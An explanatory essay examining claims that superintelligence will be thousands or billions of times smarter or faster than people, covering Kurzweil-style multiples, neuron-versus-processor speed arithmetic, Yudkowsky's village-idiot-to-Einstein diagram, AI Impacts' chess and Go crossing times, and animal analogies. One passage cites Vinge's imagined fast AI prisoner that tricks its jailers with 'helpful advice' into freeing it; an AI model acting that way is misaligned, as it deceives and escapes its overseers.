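Gawdat predicts that AI will be a billion times smarter than people, and he compares the gap to the one between a fly and Einstein. The Montreal newspaper La Presse quoted him in a January 2022 article and gave the date as the middle of this century. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio repeats the claim as "a billion times smarter than the human brain" in *Superintelligence*, a post on his website with the same title as Bostrom's book.

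The figure of a billion probably comes from Kurzweil. The date is nearly the same, and the article also quotes Gawdat as promising 20,000 years of progress this century instead of 100, which is Kurzweil's figure. But Kurzweil compared a year's output of computers with all human brains together, while the article compares AI with a single brain, which is a far smaller claim. On Kurzweil's numbers, a machine a billion times as powerful as one brain would cost only $100 in the mid-2040s.

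The fly comparison doesn't match the figure of a billion either, at least if it is based on the number of neurons, as Son's goldfish comparison is. A person has about 80 billion neurons. A billionth of that is 80, but a fly has more than 100,000.

Musk's claims don't include a multiple. He has predicted that AI will become smarter than all humans combined, but not how far beyond that it will go. The threshold is also unclear. It could be the total computing power of eight billion brains, or what eight billion people could achieve by working together, which would depend on how well they were organized.

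Taylor reports that Musk warned in 2023 that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025. Because he said "could" and "as early as", no outcome in 2025 could have proved him wrong.

### Bengio's criticism

In his post responding to the La Presse article, Bengio argued that "the best AI researchers cannot seriously make such predictions" unless they mean them as science fiction. Researchers disagree about how fast AI will advance, and he saw no scientific basis for a forecast. Research can be stuck on a problem for decades, as physics has been on unifying the fundamental forces, or speed up after a breakthrough, as AI did with deep learning. He trusts a prediction less the more exact it seems. He did not think Gawdat's job at Google qualified him to make this prediction, and added that a single AI expert's opinion would not be enough either.

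Most of this concerns timing, and someone could be wrong about the date but right about the size of the gap. AI has also advanced very quickly since 2022, but faster progress gives no way to measure "a billion times smarter". Bengio doesn't raise the problem of units, but his own confident claims avoid it because they require only a ranking. He is sure that people can build AIs at least as smart as themselves, and also smarter ones, with more data and memory and fewer human biases.

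He is less sure about AIs "wildly more intelligent than us". He points out that many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow, and that nobody has found the limits of intelligence. He treats the size of the gap as uncertain and does not conclude that it will be small. At the 2024 meeting, Son advised a 22-year-old shareholder to ignore half-baked AI experts who say there is a ceiling, but he did not explain why he thought they were wrong.

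### The numbers as figures of speech

Perhaps these numbers should not be taken literally, just as people who say they have told someone a thousand times are not giving a count. Son's remark that 100 would do as well as 10,000 fits this reading. So does his use of 10,000, which is a natural round figure for a huge amount in Japanese because the language has a single word for it, *man*, and builds larger numbers from that word.

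The difference between 10 and 10,000 matters to Masayoshi Son's argument. He told SoftBank shareholders that if AI were not massively smarter than people, "we don't need to change the way of living" (Robson, 2024, *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*). At 10,000 times, he expects everything to change. The number therefore has to mean something like "too far ahead for people to compete", and any sufficiently large number would make the same point.

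On this reading, a listener learns only that the speaker expects the machine to beat even the best human minds by a lot, which is already part of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The listener can't conclude from Gawdat's billion and Son's 10,000 that Gawdat expects a bigger gap, or from Son's move from 10 to 10,000 that he changed his mind. Similarly, if a player loses every game against two opponents, those games don't show which opponent is stronger. Son is right that 100 and 10,000 are equivalent if he means only that people would be no match for the machine.

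Son's multiple of 10,000 also doesn't show what the machine could do. At the 2024 meeting, he talked about his father, who had died of cancer the year before, and suggested that an intelligence 10,000 times greater might have saved him. Whether it could have depends on the disease and on how many experiments a cure would take, and the multiple measures neither. Son also wanted self-driving cars to cut accidents to one ten-thousandth. Anyone could check that figure by counting accidents, but it doesn't follow from the intelligence multiple, because even a driver 10,000 times as smart couldn't avoid some accidents, such as a tree falling on the car.

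Son's claims are easier to check when they don't include the multiple. When President Lee asked whether a superintelligence could win the Nobel Prize in Literature, Son replied, "I think it will", which can be checked against the Swedish Academy's awards. His case for spending $9 trillion also doesn't depend on the 10,000 multiple. In the interview with Quest, he argued that the investment would be reasonable even if the harshest critics were right and superintelligence left 95 percent of things unchanged.

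## Claims about speed of thought

A claim that a machine will think 10,000 times as fast as a person has a clear meaning, unlike a claim that it will be 10,000 times as smart. Time has a ratio scale, so a machine that does 10,000 hours of a person's work in one hour is 10,000 times as fast at it. Superintelligence as a whole is harder to define. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg said that he had tried several times and that every definition had some significant problem.

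### Neurons and processors

Most claims about speed start from hardware. In a passage of Bostrom's book that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about 2 billion cycles a second:

2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000

He also compares how fast signals travel. Nerve fibers carry them at up to 120 meters a second, while light travels at 300 million meters a second, 2.5 million times as fast. In *Scales*, the economist Robin Hanson, who has written about a future society of emulated brains, puts signal speeds at 0.5 to 120 meters a second in nerve fibers and about half the speed of light in circuit boards. By his figures, signals travel 1.25 million to 300 million times as fast in circuit boards as in nerve fibers, depending on the fiber.

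Bostrom concludes from this that slow parts limit what a brain can do, not that a machine would think ten million times as fast as a person. In under a second, a brain can't perform much more than a hundred operations in sequence, so it has to do a great many at once, and many important algorithms are hard to split up that way. Slow signals also limit its size. If any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain has to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic meters, but an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet.

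Bostrom simply assumes a speed for the fast minds he describes. He imagines one brain emulation that runs at 10,000 times the biological rate and another that runs at a million times, which would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes him as saying that the slower emulation would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. This is a slight overestimate, since a cup falls one meter in about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times normal speed.

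### Lovelock's 10,000

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that life on Earth regulates the planet's climate (the Gaia hypothesis), estimated in his book *Novacene* (2019) that cyborgs, his name for a new form of life he expected AI to give rise to, would think about 10,000 times faster than people. According to an extract in *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), he thought a gain of a million times was possible in theory but "improbable" in practice. He did not explain in the extract why the practical gain would be 100 times smaller.

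Lovelock came closer to giving a reason for the figure in an interview, BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, where he said that signals travel about 10,000 times slower along neurons than along copper wire. But if copper carries signals at about half the speed of light, a nerve signal 10,000 times slower would travel 15 kilometers a second, more than 100 times the speed of the fastest nerve fibers. The difference in signal speed is therefore much closer to the factor of a million he rejected than to 10,000. Readers can't trace the figure through his book either, because it contains no citations, as a reviewer complained in London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny*.

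Lovelock compared the gap between cyborgs and people to the gap between people and plants, since he thought that we act and think about 10,000 times faster than plants do. He expected cyborgs to watch us much as we watch a garden grow. Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, suggested that they might exhibit live humans, as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. The comparison conveys slowness well, but plants differ from people in much more than speed. Speeding up a film of a garden 10,000 times would show stems twisting toward the light, but no visible sign of thinking.

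He wrote that a flight to Australia would be 10,000 times more boring for a cyborg and would seem to take about 3,000 years. At that ratio, a 24-hour flight would seem to take 27 years. It would seem to take about 3,000 years to a mind a million times as fast as ours. He also guessed that a newly built cyborg would become aware of its surroundings in about an hour. This is consistent with the ratio of 10,000, since his own first memory of this kind came from his second year of life and 10,000 hours is about 14 months.

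Lovelock also predicted that cyborgs would soon be "thousands then millions of times more intelligent than us", and Euronews (2019) reported his view that they would easily become a million times smarter. He gave no argument for predicting a millionfold gain in intelligence, though he had found a millionfold gain in speed improbable.

### 19,000 years in a week

A familiar example uses the full million. A machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person would fit about 19,000 years of thought into a week:

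7 days × 1,000,000 = 7,000,000 days ≈ 19,165 years

If anything, this figure is too low for a machine that runs continuously, because a person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 84,000 years to work as many hours.

| Speed compared with a person | One week contains | A one-second wait seems like | A one-day experiment seems like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 weeks | 5 seconds | 5 days |
| 20 times | 20 weeks | 20 seconds | 20 days |
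| 10,000 times | 192 years | 2.8 hours | 27 years |
| 1 million times | 19,165 years | 11.6 days | 2,738 years |

The last column shows one difficulty, which is that thinking faster does not speed up experiments or construction. Lovelock expected his cyborgs to move no faster than people. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that even far smarter physicists would learn nothing new without a particle collider. In a week that gave it 19,000 years of thinking, a fast mind could run many one-day experiments side by side, but only seven if each depended on the result of the one before. It would get the full benefit of its speed only in work that requires nothing but thought, such as proving theorems.

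One mind with 19,000 years also has an advantage over 19,000 people with one year each, because it can take the steps in order and remembers its earlier findings. *Superintelligence 5* points out that the members of a group have to spend effort keeping each other informed.

### Steps per thought

The example also assumes that a machine with parts a million times as fast would think a million times as fast. But it may need many more steps for each thought. The AI researcher Ege Erdil worked this out for language models in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. On the chips of the time, which ran at about a billion cycles a second, one efficient matrix multiplication took about 100 microseconds. A typical large model had about 100 layers with at least two of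 these multiplications in each, one after another:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

A language model that takes 20 milliseconds to produce a token generates 50 tokens a second and uses about 20 million clock cycles for each one. In the same 20 milliseconds, a neuron firing at the top rate Bostrom gives, 200 times a second, fires four times. Nearly all of the hardware's speed advantage over neurons is therefore used up by the extra steps needed to produce each token.

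A commenter on Erdil's essay estimated that a machine writes roughly 20 words a second, compared with about one for a person typing quickly. The same commenter estimated that a computer multiplies 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person. Although time is measured on a ratio scale, a machine's speed multiple over humans varies by task, so anyone making a claim about speed has to specify the task.

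More recent comparisons cover whole tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is best known for its "time horizon", which does not measure speed. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, however long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a rough estimate of speed, stating that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR publishes no exact times because they vary so much with the setup and the company running the model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fall behind as tasks get harder and budgets grow.

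METR's "several times" is less than a millionth of Bostrom's ratio for components. METR also attributes much of the difference in speed to agents taking fewer actions than people, since agents can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. This is almost the reverse of the hardware argument, in which the machine finishes sooner because it takes each step faster.

Some achievements look much faster than this. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. That is about 36,000 lines a day, more than any programmer could rewrite, but several agents can share such a job, so the total doesn't show how fast any one of them was thinking.

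Gwern (2025), in *LLMs can be faster*, argues that no law of nature limits AIs to the speed of human thought, and points to chips from Groq and Cerebras that generate text with very little delay. On this view, AIs could become much faster than people even if they were not much more intelligent.

If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tries to allow for the extra steps. It assumes that the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row. Transistors switch at least a billion times a second and fast neurons fire about 100 times, so:

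1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

The supplement derives the same multiple as Lovelock's and presents it as an illustration of what physics permits. It leaves out the computing a neuron does to decide whether to fire. The supplement says it would be surprising if that computing took well over a thousand sequential steps, but acknowledges that scientists have no agreed figure for the number of transistors involved. The result depends on this guess. If each spike took a million steps instead of a thousand, the machine would be only ten times as fast as a person.

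Erdil's calculation doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, because he was describing models on the chips that ran them, while they were describing a machine nobody has built. In the discussion under Erdil's essay, an engineer who works on AI chips described such a machine, a neural network in which every connection has its own circuit, which might run one to two million times as fast as a brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, that would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one of Nvidia's H100 chips. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more per dollar.

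Energy use supports the same conclusion. *Brain Efficiency*, the essay on the physics of brains and computers, estimates that an electronic equivalent of the brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's own speed and 10 megawatts at a million times that speed. The faster version would be far hotter than the surface of the Sun if it were no bigger than a brain. A larger machine could get rid of the heat, but it would still use as much power as a million of the slow ones. Hanson likewise expects the cost of running an emulated brain to rise almost in proportion to its speed, over a wide range of speeds. Anyone who could afford one mind at a million times human speed could therefore have about a million minds at normal speed instead. They might well prefer the million minds for work that divides easily.

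### A dog's mind run very fast

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours, presumably without gaining any human insight.

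Vinge called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking, though he found it hard to say precisely what. He thought even the weak kind could be dangerous. A prisoner who thought a million times as fast as its jailers would, over some years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Ten of those years would last about five minutes for the jailers. But he also thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of years for the mind.

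The dog example shows that speed can't always make up for quality, but this is less clear for people, who can write down what they learn and build on it. Some discoveries may take more consecutive years of thought than a human lifetime allows, and a faster mind could reach them without thinking any better at any given moment. Vinge himself gives this reply some support. He wrote that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and he expected even faster simulation to bring a change as great as the one that separates humans from the lower animals.

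In chess, more thinking time has produced better play. In 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov, programs on ordinary computers could also play at the level of the top players, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think than people had. This comparison was raised in the discussion under Erdil's essay as a counterexample to the idea that any AI able to do a task must do it faster than people. It counts equally against Vinge's dog example, because the same program, running faster, would have found moves within the time limit that it otherwise missed.

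The program could use the extra time because searching through possible moves produced better answers the longer it ran. A dog has no comparable method for physics. Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it first, and a fast machine that understood its own design could spend some of its time rewiring itself.

People are a harder case than either the dog or the chess program. In the last 19,000 years they went from hunting and gathering to building computers, but billions of them took part, they ran experiments, and each generation could drop some of the previous one's mistakes. Nobody has seen one mind think alone for that long. A mind that did 19,000 years of thinking in a week might make 19,000 years' worth of discoveries, or it might make a few centuries' worth and then stop making progress.

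## The human range as a narrow band on a longer scale

Some of the best-known claims about superintelligence are drawings of an unnumbered line, where all of humanity occupies a short stretch near one end and a long empty stretch lies beyond it. Most of them follow Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that people differ from one another far less than minds in general could.

### Yudkowsky's diagrams

In *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay that appears on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky first draws intelligence as people see it in everyday life, as a horizontal line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. People picture it this way, he writes, because they only deal with other people. He then draws the line he thinks matters for AI. Mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the village idiot right next to Einstein, and the line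 continues to the right.

Yudkowsky argues from brain anatomy that the human range of intelligence is tiny. He says that all people share one brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain is much further from either of theirs in design. The argument depends on differences in design tracking differences in intelligence, but Yudkowsky doesn't defend that link.

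Yudkowsky also doesn't say how long the rest of the line is. As examples of minds that might fall there, he mentions a Jupiter Brain (a computer the size of a planet), the Elders of Arisia from E. E. Smith's science fiction, and Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's comedy. He admits that this is "the logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence".

He has a better reason to think minds could surpass Einstein's: evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and arguing over food, not for physics. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration and trillions of synapses. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day could in theory have 5,760 of them a month, but nobody comes close. This suggests that the brain wastes a lot of its capacity, but it doesn't show how much better a mind without that waste would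 be.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the longer diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit and told Yudkowsky that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap, as he had known about Jupiter Brains since he was twelve. That may explain why he imagines a longer line than Hofstadter does, but it doesn't show that Einstein and the village idiot belong close together, because someone could place them far apart and still leave room for a planet-sized mind.

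Bostrom adopted this picture in his 2014 book, writing that on "a less parochial view" a dumb person and a clever one "have nearly indistinguishable minds". *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) notes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in thinking that Einstein is probably closer to the village idiot than to a superintelligence. In a TED talk excerpted by CSER, a research center at Cambridge, Bostrom said he expected AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimp and more again to reach the village idiot. He expected it to then keep improving without stopping at the human level, so that "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", the physicist.

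The blogger Tim Urban brought similar pictures to a wide audience with *The AI Revolution* (2015), using a staircase instead of a line. In a passage quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), he wrote that a machine only two steps above us could do things we would never understand, just as a chimp can't understand that skyscrapers can be built. On his staircase, a machine near the top would be as far above us as we are above ants. Urban chose the number and height of the steps himself.

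*Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quotes a passage in which Urban also describes an AI that starts at the level of the village idiot, improves itself to Einstein's level and then makes ever bigger leaps. This AI crosses the human range quickly because it redesigns itself. It could cross a wide range quickly too, so this version doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's premise about brains.

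### From similar brains to similar ability

On the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky's essay first appeared, one reader pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. By that standard, a mouse would also belong next to Einstein. Human brains do differ far more from mouse brains than from each other, but to use this as a reply, Yudkowsky would have to say how much each difference counts. Another reader complained that the line had no units, so Einstein could be 20 percent, three times or ten times smarter than the reader, depending on the scale.

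Anna Salamon suggested in the same discussion that the line could show either how much effort it takes to design a mind or how much that mind can accomplish. Chimps are obviously much further from people than people are from each other in design effort, because the genetic differences took far longer to evolve. The gap is less obvious if the line shows accomplishment. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, though he expected the two graphs to differ less than his readers did. He said he wanted to measure whatever produces accomplishments, not the accomplishments themselves. Two identical Einsteins would have enormously different records if one were locked in an asylum while the other did physics.

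A small difference between minds can also produce a large difference in results. Suppose a project has eight steps, and the value of the result is the product of how well someone does each one. A person who is a third better than a colleague at every step will produce ten times as much:

(4 ÷ 3)⁸ ≈ 10

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that the human range is wide. As evidence, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. These results support Hofstadter if the line shows accomplishment, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's claim about minds, because the tenfold difference might come from several small advantages or from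 training.

The link between design and ability is weak in other cases too. Runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, but the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners do. Bostrom attributes humanity's power to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. *Superintelligence 8*, another set of notes from the reading group on his book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. If both are right, a small change in design sometimes affects ability more than a large one, so nobody can work out how much two minds differ in ability from how much they differ in design.

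AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* points out that similar brain design does not mean a genius would be about as easy to build as an idiot. A brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one, yet nobody would expect an engineer who had built an AI as capable as a brain-dead person to be close to building one as capable as a living person.

### How long machines took to go from beginner to champion

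If the human range were narrow and AI improved at a steady pace, a machine that reached beginner level would soon pass human champions. AI Impacts compared this expectation with the history of AI progress on several tasks.

| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner to top human level | Later progress, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years (1957–2006) | At least 14 years |
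| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) | At least 3 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | 4 to 10 years | 33 to 38 years (to 1994) | 13 years, to perfect play |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 21 years (1998–2018) | At least 2 years |
| ImageNet (labeling photographs) | Over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | At least 5 years |

The dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from an unsourced graph by Moravec. It dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka's rating passed the highest human rating, rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player overall. Using 1997 would shorten the crossing to 40 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about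 the early programs, which rarely played in human tournaments.

The draughts program Chinook became champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* therefore rates it as only close to the best human that year. In the strategy video game StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional in 2018, but Korzekwa (2020) notes that this doesn't make it better than every human player. Even if each of these dates is wrong by several years, machines took decades to cross the human range in all four games.

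The photograph test is the exception, but it covers less of the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (AI Impacts, 2020) used five people, including AI Impacts staff, as its untrained group. Given five guesses for each photograph, they were right 74 to 89 percent of the time. The only expert was an annotator who had learned many of the categories and still got 5.1 percent wrong. In those three years, AI went from matching a casual human attempt to matching one well-practiced person. Labeling photographs has no world champion, so nobody knows how well a gifted specialist would do.

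How quickly Go programs crossed the human range also depends on where one starts counting. In 1997, the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls that he had once used this rapid change as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Go programs had been improving gradually through the human range for decades, so the example fits that view only if one looks at the last few months.

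Some recent changes have been much faster. In comparisons by the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters' lead over the best AI systems fell from 20 points a question to almost nothing between spring 2025 and spring 2026. In mathematics, AI went from olympiad problems in 2024 to famous open conjectures in 2026. These cases cover only the top of the human range. Language models have also stayed near the human level longer than Yudkowsky expected, as he said in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4, which could do some things better than most people and others much worse.

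A crossing time depends on how fast AI is improving as well as on how wide the range is. If performance keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

years to cross = log₂(best human ÷ weakest human) ÷ doublings per year

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about 0.6 times a year. At that pace, crossing a tenfold human range would take five and a half years, compared with just over one year at three doublings a year. Two fields could therefore have human ranges of the same width even if AI took five times as long to cross one as the other.

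Comparing how long AI spent below the human range with how long it spent inside that range partly solves this problem. Most of the scale in Yudkowsky's diagram is below the village idiot, and only the photograph test clearly fits that pattern, with over 14 years below the human range and three inside it. The first complete chess program already played like a human beginner. But mice can't play chess at all, as Alexander observes, so chess records leave out most of the distance between a mouse and a person. An engineer could write a chess program without first giving a machine the vision, movement and common sense that a mouse or a child has.

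How quickly AI crosses the human range also depends on whether one times a whole field or a single system. AlphaZero started as a beginner at chess and passed the best human players after some hours of playing against itself. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post, doesn't count this as a fast crossing because the first programs at a low human level had appeared decades earlier. That is the right way to time the field, but those decades include waiting for faster computers and for someone to think of AlphaZero's method.

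### Explanations for a wide human range

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data, and he tried several ways of reconciling the two. Grace's own explanation is that every generation acquires new harmful mutations. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, even if the machine was very hard to design, so people with nearly the same brain design could still differ widely in ability. Alexander accepted that mutations might cause much of the variation, but he thought this did not solve the main puzzle, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the one between that person and Einstein.

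Another possibility is that brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer on which her parents allow only Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build it from Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second however powerful the computer is. Most people may play chess in a similar way, while masters use more of the brain's real power. A bad human player could then be close to the worst player possible. Alexander's counterexample is driving, which relies on the seeing and moving that brains evolved to do. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

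He also considered that machines might be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, so that only the average looks human. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any driver but may not cope with ice or an animal on the road. He was still surprised by how often the average fell within the human range. In games, this may be because opponents look for weaknesses. A chess program that never misses a short tactical trick will still lose to a player who can steer the game toward long-term plans, and it won't become champion until its planning improves.

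Finally, Alexander asked whether Hofstadter might be right. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimp's 20 and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein, including over 37 to get there from the village idiot. The scores are invented, but they show that people can be far above every other animal and still differ enormously among themselves. He found weak support in brain volume, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters in a sample of 46 men, compared with 275 to 500 in chimps.

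In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, the researcher Matthew Barnett argues that people in this dispute confuse competence with the ability to learn. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated chess player, would easily beat Barnett, but Carlsen has practiced for hours a day since the age of five and Barnett has hardly practiced at all. People listen and read at similar speeds, and Barnett thinks they also learn at similar speeds if they have the same background and motivation. He contrasts Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000 games of Go in his life, with AlphaGo, which needed about 100 million, or 2,000 times as many, to become as good.

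If Barnett is right, crossing times are weak evidence about Yudkowsky's diagram. Einstein would have been a chess beginner on the day he learned the rules, so the distance from beginner to champion doesn't measure the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. One reply to *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* makes a similar point about schooling, arguing that the median person a thousand years ago couldn't write or do arithmetic, though brains have hardly changed since.

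But people do seem to differ in their ability to learn. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) describes a skill, some mixture of spatial reasoning and dexterity, that its author is very bad at and finds extremely hard to improve. The author thinks the low skill results from slow learning, but has found no good explanation for the slow learning. Barnett agrees that some people may never manage calculus however hard they try, and attributes this to a "broken part". His claim that people have nearly equal learning ability applies fully only to people with no harmful mutations, and he concedes that no such people exist.

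### Chess in rating points

Chess is the best place to compare the human range with the space above it, because the ratings cover both. AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 points. The highest human rating on record is Carlsen's 2,882, from 2014, and the best engine in July 2020 had 3,558:

human range: 2,882 − 800 = 2,082 points

engine's lead: 3,558 − 2,882 = 676 points

The engine's lead over Carlsen is about a third of the human range, measured from the beginner to Carlsen. This looks much more like Hofstadter's picture than Yudkowsky's, although engines have improved since 2020.

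But ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points representing a tenfold difference in strength. If the beginner has a strength of 1, then Carlsen has about 160,000 and the engine about 7.9 million. On a linear scale of strength, everyone from the beginner to Carlsen fits into the first 2 percent, and the engine's lead over Carlsen takes up the rest. The same three ratings therefore produce Yudkowsky's diagram if one plots strength, and Hofstadter's if one plots its logarithm.

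Ratings predict results, with a draw counted as half a win. Neither version measures how much chess a player understands. A lead of 676 points means that the engine should score about 98 points in 100 games against Carlsen at his peak, which is equivalent to odds of 49 to 1. It doesn't mean that the engine knows a third more about chess or sees 49 times as far ahead.

The comparison also assumes that engine and human ratings are on the same scale. Players earn ratings by playing others in the same pool, and two pools need not share a zero point. AI Impacts used a list from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates computers, while human ratings come from tournaments between people. Only games between the two groups can connect the lists, and top players now have little reason to play serious matches they expect to lose. If the engine list were 200 points too high, the lead over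 Carlsen would fall from 676 points to 476. The engine list reflects faster computers as well as better chess programs. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* notes that the top program of 1984 ran on a 4-megahertz processor and the top program of 2020 on a 3.6-gigahertz one.

With those reservations, the ratings can be used to test Bostrom's claim that AI would rush past the human level. Between 1957 and 2006 the best program's rating rose from about 800 to 2,902, or 43 points a year. Between 2006 and 2020 the best engine's rating rose another 656 points, or 47 a year. Bostrom was right that progress wouldn't stop at the human level, but programs took 49 years to cross the human range and then kept improving at about the same rate. If engines kept gaining 47 points a year, their lead over Carlsen would equal the whole human range in about 2050.

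### The space above the best humans

Whether people differ slightly or enormously in intelligence, they could be close to the limit of what any mind can do or far below it. AI Impacts says its argument for a wide human range doesn't cover the space above humans. Yudkowsky's anatomical argument doesn't cover it either, although his diagram shows a long line there.

Alexander thought a wide human range might be a reason to expect a large gap. If evolution produced people so much smarter than chimps in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He saw that this didn't match the AI of 2017, when improving a chess engine or a self-driving car took a lot of work. He offered the idea only because he couldn't think of another explanation for such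 a wide range.

The games suggest that how far programs can surpass people varies from task to task. In draughts, programs took up to 38 years to reach the champion's level and 13 more to reach perfect play, which guarantees at least a draw from the starting position. No program can do better than that against a perfect opponent, though it could still get better at beating weak ones. In chess, programs took 49 years to pass the best human, and 14 years later they were still improving, with no known upper limit. In 1994, progress toward champion level looked much the same in both games and gave no indication of how much further programs would improve in either.

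## Comparisons with animals and children

Yudkowsky put a mouse and a chimp on his line to suggest how much room there might be above Einstein. Other writers don't use a line and say that a superintelligence will be to people what people are to snails, chimpanzees or small children. Son makes the same kind of comparison with goldfish, Gawdat with a fly and Lovelock with plants. Many of these comparisons are mainly about whether people could understand or control a superintelligence, or whether it would care about them, even though they sound like statements about the size of the gap.

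| Who | Year | Comparison | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2014 | A person "compared with a beetle or a worm" | Size of the gap |
| Bostrom | 2014 | People compared with elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees | Abilities the lesser mind lacks |
| Urban | 2015 | A chimp that can't understand that skyscrapers can be built | Comprehension |
| Hawking | 2015 | "exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails" | Size of the gap |
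| Hawking | 2015 | "too bad for the ants" | Care |
| Hinton | 2025 | "in charge of a playground of three-year-olds and you worked for them" | Control |
| Hinton | 2025 | "a mother being controlled by her baby" | Control and care |
| Hinton | 2026 | "a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult" | Control |

### Snails, ants, beetles and worms

In 2015, a Reddit user asked the physicist Stephen Hawking how an AI could become smarter than its creator. Hawking replied that once AI was better than people at designing AI, an intelligence explosion might ultimately lead to "machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails". His full answer, in Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking says we're going to get left in the dust*, gives no date for this. Elsewhere he repeated the sentence and added that computers would probably overtake people within a hundred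 years, but a machine could overtake people without being nearly as far ahead as the snail comparison suggests.

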